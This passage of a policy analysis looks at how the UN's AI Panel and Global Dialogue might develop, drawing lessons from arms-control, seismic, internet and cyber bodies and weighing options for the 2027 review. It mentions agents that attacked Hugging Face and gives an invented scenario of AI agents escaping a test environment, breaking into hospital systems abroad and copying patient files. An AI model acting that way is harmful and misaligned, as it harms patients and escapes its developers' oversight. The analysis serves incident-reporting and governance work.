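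The commissioners spent their first year on practical work, writing the procedures for dismantling surplus launchers. They turned to compliance in early 1975, at a special session that the Americans requested. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces the State Department's account of eight questions from the American side and six from the Soviet side. Five of them show the range:

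| Asked by | Question | Reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Were new underground silos meant for extra missiles? | No, for launch control | The US accepted this in 1977, after more intelligence |
| US | Had the USSR used an air defence radar in a forbidden missile defence test? | It had tested no air defence radar that way | The activity soon stopped |
| US | Was the SS-19 missile too big to count as "light"? | The USSR had rejected the American definition in 1972 | Negotiators settled the definition in the next treaty |
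| USSR | Did covers over American silos hide them from satellites? | No, they kept out the weather | The US shrank the covers by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| USSR | Could the US reactivate its old Atlas and Titan launchers? | Not easily or quickly | Discussion ended in mid-1975 |

In another case, the Soviets admitted, before the Americans could ask, that they had missed a deadline to dismantle 41 old launchers. They accepted an American demand not to start sea trials of new missile submarines until the work was done, and finished it by the date they had promised.

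The State Department wrote its account while the administration was asking the Senate to approve the next treaty, SALT II, so it had a reason to show the Commission working well. But the account includes awkward cases, such as one in which the United States decided to change its own practice after a Soviet complaint. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, had retired from government by then and gave the senators a similar account. He thought privacy had helped because the two sides could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders called it a violation.

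The Commission had no inspectors, but neither side had to rely on what the other chose to reveal, because both governments had satellites. The treaty barred each from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding what they were meant to monitor. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had kept the United States from raising a question.

The SS-19 case shows the problem with leaving a term undefined. On the last day of the 1972 talks, the American delegation announced what it would regard as a "heavy" missile, and the Soviets disagreed. The larger SS-19 therefore broke no rule when it appeared. Graybeal concluded that one side's statements do not bind the other. The Co-Chairs' summary of a Dialogue is likewise not binding.

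The Commission faced a more serious test in 1983, when the United States found that the Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. American officials raised it in the Commission and elsewhere for more than five years. In 1986, a British minister told the House of Lords that the Americans had received no satisfactory reply (Hansard, 1986).

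In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in Moscow that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Commission had let the Americans ask about the radar repeatedly, but it could not make the Soviets answer honestly. Washington also used the Commission less than it could have. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the first Reagan administration heavily played down the Commission between 1981 and 1985, while accusations of Soviet cheating in the press made private talks harder.

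The Commission gained few powers in its 29 years because it had most of them from the start. Its members did agree on new rules about which sites counted as test ranges, and on a quicker way to notify each other of nuclear accidents. SALT II would have added more, including a shared database of weapons, but the Senate never approved it. From 1993 it also included Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records the end of the Commission's 55th session, which settled the line between permitted and forbidden missile defences, but the resulting agreements never took effect.

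The treaty was "of unlimited duration", but either side could leave with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty and its Commission ended the following June. The United States and Russia later created a similar commission under the New START treaty, which also provided for regular data exchanges and on-site inspections, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. New START has now ended too.

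### Twenty years of rehearsal

Since the 1950s, governments had argued about whether anyone could detect a secret underground nuclear test. Seismometers record both explosions and earthquakes, so seismologists have to tell them apart. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a talk by an Italian seismologist, the British proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land in 1958, and a 1969 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI estimated that 50 to 100 good stations would be enough. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them.

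By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor nuclear tests to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963. No wider ban followed, so technical limits cannot have been the only obstacle.

Sweden persisted, and the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976) shows its delegate proposing a group of experts on how countries could jointly monitor a comprehensive test ban. The conference set up the group that July, and governments appointed its members. According to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic research institute, their job was to help verify a "potential" treaty, so taking part did not require supporting a ban.

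The experts had no power to question a government. They worked out which measurements each country should send, in what form, and how a central office could combine them to locate an event. They then tested these arrangements in trials. In 1984 they exchanged basic readings over the telecommunications network that the world's weather services use. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings through four experimental data centres, including ones in Moscow and Washington. In a third trial, from 1995, they ran a prototype of a permanent system.

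The members could keep working when Cold War tensions were high, probably because they left the political question alone. The Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a comprehensive ban in 1982, but the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts unanimously adopted its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* in 1984. Ola Dahlman of Sweden was still chairman when the group met for its 44th session in May 1996. The group would have had much less to hand over if its leaders and methods had changed every two years.

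The politics changed after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), 156 states supported a negotiating mandate in December 1993, and talks opened the next month. Under the mandate, negotiators were to take the seismic experts' work into account. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, drew lessons for a permanent network from the third trial while diplomats were still negotiating the text.

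The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and provides for 50 main seismic stations, 120 supporting ones and other kinds of sensor. NORSAR reports that Svein Mykkeltveit, who had helped plan the third trial, worked on verification at the new test-ban organisation from 1997 to 2019.

The group never gained any power over states. It finished its work in 1996, and a new body took over its methods and some of its people. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring stations are running and have recorded all of North Korea's nuclear tests. The group's work saved the negotiators from starting on verification from scratch, which may be why the talks took less than three years, but it would be too generous to credit the experts with the treaty.

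The Network's joint tests of AI models resemble these trials more than anything the Panel or the Dialogue does. But the seismologists worked for the same conference that later negotiated the treaty, and the rival powers took part. The Network has no comparable forum to use its results, and China is not a member.

### The Internet forum

The Internet Governance Forum was a compromise reached at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Many governments wanted an international body to supervise the Internet's names and addresses, which ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed under a contract with the US government. The United States refused, and states settled for a yearly meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. In their agreement, the Tunis Agenda, they stated that the forum would have "no oversight function" and asked for a decision within five years on whether to continue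 it.

CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the General Assembly renewed the mandate in 2010 and 2015 and made the forum permanent in December 2025. Across twenty annual meetings, the forum added working groups that continue between sessions, but it did not gain the power to make decisions. Well over a hundred countries and regions started their own forums during that time.

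The biggest change in the field happened outside the forum in 2016, when the US government gave up its contract with ICANN. Engineers, companies, governments and campaigners had worked out the plan for this through ICANN's own procedures. People discussed the plan at the forum but did not vote on it there. Separate bodies handled standards for how networks connect, and their members did not want to hand that work to a UN conference.

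Some of the forum's strongest supporters preferred that it not negotiate texts. When there is no text to negotiate, a campaigner can speak on nearly equal terms with a minister. Once there is one, governments usually want to draft it alone. Global Partners Digital had the same worry about the Dialogue in 2025. At each renewal, supporters had a reason to promise that the forum would stay as it was, because a request for new powers could have lost it the votes it needed to survive.

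The forum has modest influence. The UN General Assembly listed the outcomes of the forum's 2025 meeting in Norway among the inputs to its twenty-year review of digital policy. But there were several other inputs, including a report by a UN commission and the results of a conference on development finance, so nobody can say how much the forum affected the review.

Of the four bodies, the forum is the most like the Dialogue. The Dialogue has one advantage over it, the common understandings due in 2027. Without them, the Dialogue could last as long as the forum and produce as few decisions.

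### Cyberspace, from temporary groups to a contact list

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998. From 2004, the General Assembly appointed a series of small expert groups, each for a year or two. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. Russia and the United States then sponsored rival processes, and the General Assembly approved both.

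The rival processes each ended in a consensus report in 2021, and states continued with a single working group open to all. In July 2025, after four years of talks, the group agreed on a permanent UN mechanism, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts among the group's major outcomes. According to interface's *The New United Nations Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, states had been discussing how to move beyond temporary groups since 2019, so agreeing on permanence alone took them six years.

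The groups survived their quarrels partly because each one began from its predecessors' texts, so a government that disliked the process had to explain why it was abandoning norms it had already endorsed. According to the UN's transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the UN's disarmament chief told the new body's first plenary that states had regularly reached consensus on cybersecurity even when the wider security climate was poor.

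Even with a permanent mechanism, Russia still wants legally binding agreements, while Western governments want states to carry out the existing norms first. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that permanence "resolves less than it promises", because the same divide has moved into a permanent venue where decisions still require consensus. As early evidence for this view, Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the organisational meeting ended without agreement on an agenda.

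The chair is Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. She opened the first plenary less than two weeks after that meeting. The cyber and AI talks evidently draw on the same few diplomats, so habits from the cyber talks may reach the AI talks without any formal link.

The working group's most practical product is a directory of contacts. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert whom other states can reach about a serious incident. The directory opened in 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts still respond.

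The UN does not appear to publish how often states use the directory for real incidents. Test messages show that somebody is reading the inbox, but not that a government will explain itself. At the July 2026 plenary, a delegate still listed the directory's "continued operationalization" as a topic for further work, according to the UN transcript. *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), by the Russian association NAIIS, says that Moscow also wants to improve the directory.

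The directory could be useful even if it is rarely used. National cyber response teams already exchange warnings through their own networks, and a health ministry with a hospital infected by malware would probably call them first. The directory matters more for countries outside those networks and during crises between governments that barely communicate.

One of the eleven norms comes close to a duty to reply. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests for help when another country's critical infrastructure is attacked, and to requests to curb such attacks from their own territory. A government that ignores a request breaks no law and faces no procedure. Still, a country under attack can find a contact in the directory and cite the norm, whereas the Dialogue provides neither a contact nor a text to cite.

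### What made the difference

| Test | Arms control commission | Seismic experts | Internet forum | Cyber mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Yes, until the US left the treaty | 20 years, under renewed mandates | Permanent since 2025 | Permanent since 2026 |
| Access to information | Each side's satellites | Data that governments sent for trials | No | What states choose to share |
| Commitments to review against | Treaty limits | None until 1996 | None | Eleven voluntary norms |
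| Duty to reply | Duty to consider questions, not to disclose | No | No | Voluntary norm and contact list |
| Power to adjust rules | Yes, if both sides agreed | Technical methods only | No | Non-binding texts, by consensus |

All four bodies do well on continuity, but continuity is a poor predictor of how they do on the other tests. The Internet forum and the commission both lasted for decades, but only the commission could examine a breach. The founding texts explain more. Washington and Moscow wrote the duty to consider questions into their treaty, while the states in Tunis ruled out oversight in the text that created the forum. These cases give little support to supporters of the UN bodies who expect them to gain powers with age.

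The cyber groups are the best example of slow growth. They started without agreed rules and gained norms, a contact list and a permanent forum. But it took 28 years, and everything they gained is voluntary. Such growth seems to happen when governments keep adding to an agreed text, so well-attended meetings without one would not produce it.

Independent evidence also mattered. American officials could photograph a silo without Moscow's permission, and seismic waves can be detected across borders. Because each side knew that the other could check, a false answer was risky, and some replies probably reached Geneva for that reason. Krasnoyarsk is the exception, but even there satellite evidence kept the question open until a Soviet government wanted to answer it.

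Both superpowers also stood to gain from raising questions and to lose if the other side walked away. The Soviets complained about American silo covers as readily as the Americans complained about Soviet radars. The Internet forum had no such balance, because the United States already had the arrangement it preferred and could let others talk without changing it.

Finally, technical work needed negotiators who would use it. The seismologists' methods were ready when negotiations began in 1994, and climate negotiators were waiting for the IPCC's early reports. The Internet forum's participants produced many thoughtful documents, but no negotiating committee was instructed to use them.

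### Where AI is different

The Commission discussed weapons that belonged to the two governments represented on it. When the American commissioner asked about a silo, his counterpart could get the answer from his own government. If Beijing asked Washington about an agent built by OpenAI, an American official would have to ask the company, which did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

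Governments have dealt with the obstacle of private ownership before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of commercial plants, and member states had to pass laws making companies declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. But the treaty has clear prohibitions, and the chemical industry largely supported it.

The speed of AI development is a harder problem. The dispute over Krasnoyarsk lasted about six years, and the radar was still standing at the end. A dispute about an AI model would usually outlast the model. The best score on CyberGym, the software-flaw test that the Panel cites, more than tripled in about a year. Seismologists could work slowly because earthquakes behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so a trial from the 1980s was still useful a decade later. The Network's engineers, by contrast, have to redesign their tests as agents learn to do new things.

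Governments have also not agreed on any limit for AI that is as easy to check as a cap of 100 launchers. Satellite photographs can show a new data centre, but not which model the company is training inside or what that model can do. So even a government with good intelligence would struggle to supply the kind of evidence that kept the Commission's work tied to the facts.

A numerical limit would have its own problem, because developers could evade it. Graybeal warned the senators that an exact definition of a forbidden test could invite the other side to design around it. An AI developer could similarly stay just below a cap on the computing power used in training and improve the model in other ways. The Commission dealt with such gaps by combining some general wording with regular meetings to argue over what the wording covered. Limits on AI would need both more urgently than limits on missiles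 did, because gaps would open faster.

The difference in membership also weakens the comparison. Two governments can bargain over a silo cover in private in a way that 193 cannot, and a consensus rule lets any one government block the rest. An AI channel between two or three governments would be more like the Commission than the Dialogue is.

Part of the Commission's work did not depend on limits on weapons. In a separate agreement of 1971, the two governments had promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and raise the risk of war. The commissioners spent part of 1975 and 1976 working out how to send those messages faster. States could make a similar promise about AI agents that break into computer systems abroad, without first agreeing on how capable a model may be. They would then need laws requiring companies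 to report such incidents to them quickly.

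## What the 2027 UN review can decide

Governments could agree at any session of the General Assembly to tell each other about AI incidents. The most likely session is the one that opens in September 2027, because it includes the review of the Global Digital Compact, which resolution 79/325 refers to in two paragraphs. Paragraph 8 concerns a text that governments should agree on before the review, and paragraph 12 concerns the future of the Panel and the Dialogue.

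### Paragraphs 8 and 12

Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. The consultations must take account of the Co-Chairs' summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but only governments decide what is agreed. The result informs the 2027 review and later discussions.

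The UN General Assembly set no date for the consultations and did not say how governments "agree" or what happens if the consultations fail. Because they are not a formal meeting of the Assembly, there is no obvious way to hold a vote, and diplomats in such talks usually treat one firm objection as a failure to agree. The United States therefore has more power over the common understandings than over the survival of the two bodies. If the talks failed, the Co-Chairs could describe where governments differed, but this would be another summary that no state has accepted.

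Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference during the review, but it does not have to. Most Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority of those who vote for or against. A resolution to continue both bodies would pass easily unless many of the governments that approved the Panel's members change their minds.

The Assembly can also amend its own resolutions whenever a majority wants to, so it does not need paragraph 12 to give the Panel more staff or the Dialogue a new format. The paragraph mainly makes the future of the two bodies a natural subject for a high-level meeting. States could keep either body and let the other lapse, although without the Dialogue the Panel would lose the meeting at which it presents its report.

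### If the General Assembly decides nothing

The Panel and the Dialogue would probably continue, because Resolution 79/325 gives neither of them an end date. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and named the 2026 and 2027 events as the places where it would "initially" meet, which implies later meetings. The Assembly can set an end date when it wants one, as it did when it renewed the Internet Governance Forum for fixed periods in 2010 and 2015.

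A government that wanted to end the bodies could reply that deciding on their "continuation" would be pointless if they continued anyway. This is a weaker reading, because states could easily have written that the mandate ends unless the Assembly renews it. But it might be enough to start an argument over whether the UN Secretariat should keep spending staff time on the bodies.

If the General Assembly did nothing, the third Dialogue would take place in Geneva in 2028, since the meeting alternates between Geneva and New York. Somebody would have to choose which conference it accompanies. The president of the Assembly could go on appointing two Co-Chairs a year. But the instruction to seek common understandings applies only to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, so their successors would have no mandate to negotiate, and governments would lose the only part of the process meant to produce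 agreed text.

The Panel's members would keep their seats until 11 February 2029, about 17 months after the review. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to launch an open call and recommend 40 names, but it is unclear whether this was to happen once or every three years. The first selection took 170 days from the adoption of the resolution to the appointments. At that pace, a new selection would have to begin by late August 2028, just before the Assembly's 2027–28 session ends, to avoid a gap. Governments could therefore leave the Panel's future unsettled in September 2027 and still have most of a year to decide.

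### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | The president of the General Assembly appoints the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |
| 31 December 2026 | Secretary-General António Guterres's term ends |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The Dialogue meets in New York, informed by the Panel's first full annual report |
| By September 2027 | The Co-Chairs seek common understandings and write their summary |
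| September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 11 February 2029 | All 40 Panel members' terms end |

The Co-Chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations. They are an unusual pair because Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, while South Korea has its own safety institute and belongs to the Network. The Co-Chairs have 199 days between their appointment and the Dialogue, seven weeks fewer than their predecessors had, and they must also negotiate a text.

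The order of events makes this harder. López and Tammsaar took nine weeks to publish their summary of the Geneva meeting. If Williams and Cha take as long, theirs will appear in early July 2027, about ten weeks before the Assembly's new session opens. Williams and Cha would do better to start the consultations in the winter, and paragraph 8 does not prevent this. But governments would then be negotiating before the Panel has published its full report. The Panel's Co-Chairs could help by describing the main findings in one of their exchanges with the General Assembly early in 2027.

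Governments may settle part of the outcome before the review opens. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that the UN's role in governing technology could depend on a procedural decision about the review's scope "that almost nobody is watching". The review must also cover connectivity, data and cybersecurity, so AI could easily get little time. Schoemaker works at the UN's university and has some reason to want the UN to matter. Still, if governments agree that the review's purpose is to take stock of progress since 2024, it would be a poor place to propose a contact list for AI incidents. Small delegations are the most likely to miss the talks that set this purpose.

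### A new Secretary-General

On 30 November 2026 the Security Council held its tenth informal poll on a successor to Secretary-General Guterres. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of the 15 votes, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

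The post of secretary-general will fall vacant if the Security Council has recommended nobody by the end of December and states have not agreed on an interim arrangement, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Στενεύουν τα χρονικά περιθώρια για την εκλογή νέου γενικού γραμματέα του ΟΗΕ*. The UN Charter has no provision for extending the old term or promoting the deputy. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reports that Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, spoke of "caretaker or interim options". It also cites Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who thinks a last-minute compromise is more likely than a vacancy.

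The choice of the next Secretary-General affects both bodies because the Secretary-General supplies their staff. A successor could move people out of ODET, replace Gill as its head or stop looking for donors, all without a General Assembly decision. Waltz says Washington wants a candidate who can resolve conflicts, and he has asked whether tripling the UN budget has brought three times as much peace. Although the United States has no veto over the Panel in the General Assembly, it can veto candidates for Secretary-General, who runs the Panel's secretariat. China can also veto candidates and wants the UN to lead on AI, so a declared opponent of the Panel would also struggle to be chosen. A successor with other priorities seems more likely. An interim Secretary-General would probably avoid new commitments in the months when the two Co-Chairs need the most help.

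### Proposals from New York University

The most detailed plan dates from January 2026, before the first Dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that states negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single document with six annexes. One annex would set out how to evaluate frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Another would define the minimum documentation for an AI system and help countries recognise each other's rules. The other four would cover honest information online, access to computing power, governments' own use of AI, and institutions.

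The proposal also includes a 24-month timetable. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline, a year developing the content with the Panel's help, and six months negotiating. A small secretariat would keep the process going, and a group drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society would advise it on procedure.

The plan gives the common understandings a possible structure, but it would require the two bodies to exceed their mandate. Camelli and de Mooij describe a Panel that validates safety data and defines evaluation protocols, whereas resolution 79/325 only allows it to analyse existing research. Their annex on information would contain "enforceable expectations" for platforms, which the General Assembly cannot impose. The plan is also already late, because governments left Geneva without agreeing on an outline.

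The annex on institutions looks the most useful for 2027. The Secretary-General would map the existing bodies, identify gaps and present several models, such as an AI governance council, a mechanism for coordinating UN agencies or a global observatory. A resolution could request the annex in one sentence, and governments could consider the models without having to accept any of them.

By November the Center's advice was more modest. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), which he wrote alone, de Mooij advises Williams and Cha to use the Panel's work to guide their consultations and the structure of the Dialogue. He notes that, according to the first Co-Chairs, governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. He also expects the common understandings to set a precedent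 for what the Dialogue becomes. That seems right, because if governments agree on two pages in 2027, participants in a later Dialogue can ask what governments have done about them.

### Proposals from civil society

On 31 July 2026, five coalitions of non-governmental groups published a joint account of the Geneva meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They ask governments to converge on shared human rights frameworks for risk assessment and incident reporting, and they want the Dialogue to prepare "binding public accountability standards" for everyone who builds or sells AI. They also want red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments would ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

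The Dialogue most lacks commitments precise enough to review, and red lines would supply them. Governments could check a ban on mass facial recognition in public places fairly easily, because in many countries the cameras are visible and the contracts are public. A ban on "manipulative" design would be much harder to apply, since companies and regulators would argue over where persuasion becomes manipulation. One item on the list, AI that enables lethal force, largely falls outside the Dialogue, which excludes military uses. Governments that use facial recognition widely would presumably resist the other red lines.

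The coalitions' most practical idea is for governments to account for AI through existing procedures, such as the Universal Periodic Review of human rights. Under that review, a government could already ask another how its police use face recognition or how citizens can appeal against automated benefits decisions, and it would usually get a public response. This would provide a limited form of AI review almost immediately. It would not assess whether frontier models are safe, because the procedure examines states and is staffed by human rights experts.

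Their smaller requests are for help with visas, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who never get to speak to contribute. Williams and Cha could grant the last two on their own.

### The declaration of 21 September 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration on frontier AI on the day the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident. The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. However, dpa-AFX and others reported that 22 countries had adopted it.

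Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did South Korea or Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassadors will lead the consultations. Five of the Network's ten members signed. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

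The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

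An institution like that would come close to having both a review function and a consultative function. Reviewers would have standards to measure against, and verification would let them see more than companies publish. A meeting called because a model had crossed a threshold would be a form of consultation, though the declaration mentions no duty to answer questions there. But developers do most of the measuring, so unless the institution had its own testers, it could convene states only after a company reported that a model had crossed a threshold.

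The declaration binds nobody, creates no agency and defines no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The word "explore" commits the signatories to very little. Its sponsors also do not insist that the proposed institution belong to the UN. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *AI*, retelling an interview with Politico, reports that Stubb would prefer an agency inside the UN system but wants to leave this open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under its coming British presidency, would take it up.

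This flexibility makes sense if the aim is to win over the United States, but it disadvantages poorer countries, which have a vote in the General Assembly and mostly no seat in the G7 or G20. The signatories could keep both routes open by asking for an options paper at the 2027 review, much as Camelli and de Mooij suggest. Norway paid for their study, so its diplomats presumably know the idea. Twenty countries are far short of a majority of 193, but five of them (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the Group of 77, which would have to supply most of the votes.

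### An illustration: AI agents in a hospital network

The following case is invented. It borrows its pace from the events of July 2026.

A company in State A is testing AI agents that look for software flaws. From 10 to 12 January 2028, some of them escape their test environment and break into a computer system that several hospitals in State B share. The agents copy patient files, and the hospitals cancel operations for two days. State B's police suspect a criminal gang. The company finds evidence against its own agents on 19 January, a week after the attack ended, which is how long OpenAI took.

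**Unchanged mandate.** State B calls its partners in other national cyber response teams, and it can use the UN's contact list for cyber incidents if both states have joined. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a role yet. The company decides when and how much to tell the public. If it publishes a full report, the Panel can write a brief, which would appear around 22 March if the Panel worked as fast as it did in 2026. State B can question the Panel's Co-Chairs at their next exchange with the General Assembly, but they know only what the company has published. In the summer, State B's minister can speak about the cancelled operations for three minutes at the Dialogue in Geneva, but State A's minister doesn't have to respond.

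Suppose that in 2027 the Assembly had asked every government to name an official as its contact point for AI incidents and had told the Co-Chairs to hold closed consultations every three months. On 17 January, State B's investigators trace the attack to a cloud service in State A, and their official writes to his counterpart there. She asks the companies concerned. The developer replies, truthfully, that it knows of no problem, and she passes this on. Two days later the developer discovers what happened, but no law requires it to correct its answer, so State B may go on looking for criminals.

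The arrangement still helps. At the March meeting State B asks again, and the Co-Chairs record whether State A answered. State A can also admit the mistake in private, which is easier than in front of several thousand people. But State B has to suspect the right country before it can ask. If the agents had hidden their origin well, its official would not have known which country to write to.

**Duty to notify.** Suppose now that both states have joined a treaty that requires each government to warn any country harmed by an AI system on that government's territory. State A's law gives the company 24 hours to report to a national agency, and the treaty gives the agency 72 hours to pass the warning on. The company reports on 20 January, and by 23 January State B learns which flaw the agents used and which files they copied. The hospitals then fix the flaw. Other countries that use the same software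 are also warned, which may be the largest benefit.

Here State B does not need to know whom to ask. But the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company discovers the problem, which took OpenAI weeks. A company that monitors its agents poorly would have nothing to report, so a useful law would also have to require monitoring. The duty to report would have made little difference in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility a day after it found the evidence. It would matter more with a company that hoped nobody would find out.

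Even if State B received its notice on time, it would have to trust the company's account, because none of these three arrangements gives it the right to inspect the logs.

### Resolution, treaty or national law

| Change | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Keep both bodies; stagger Panel members' terms | General Assembly resolution |
| Contact points, regular consultations, a record of unanswered questions | Resolution; each state chooses whether to take part |
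| Permanent analysts for the Panel | Resolution and a budget decision by a two-thirds majority |
| Companies must report incidents to their own government | National law, or EU law |
| Governments must warn each other | Treaty, with national laws that make companies report |
| Inspectors may examine a developer's systems and records | Treaty and national law |

In 2027, the Assembly could make every change in the first three rows. It could also ask for a first draft of a treaty and recommend that governments pass reporting laws. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. Without a treaty, only the Security Council could impose a duty to notify.

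Some critics would bypass the UN. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, dismisses the September declaration as too slow, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carry on. He says politicians are losing control of those companies, not of a technology. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

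He is right that national law works faster, and reporting laws in the United States and China alone would cover the developers of most leading models. Existing laws may do less than he hopes. Küsters found that the EU's AI Act probably does not cover incidents during testing, and hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when no person directed the AI agents. A reporting law in one country also protects hospitals in another only if somebody passes the warning on.

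Governments have a quicker way to make such rules on health. The World Health Organization's constitution lets its assembly adopt regulations on the spread of disease, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. Under these regulations, governments must report a potentially serious outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it. The General Assembly has no comparable power over AI, and states would have to negotiate a treaty to give a new institution that power.

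A treaty need not take as long as Spielkamp fears. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. That September, states including the Soviet Union signed a convention that obliges governments to warn other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it entered into force in October. The negotiators could move quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. In 2027, governments could agree on a voluntary format for reporting AI incidents as one of their common understandings, which would give later negotiators a similar start. However, instruments in a neighbouring country cannot detect an AI agent's escape as they can detect radiation.
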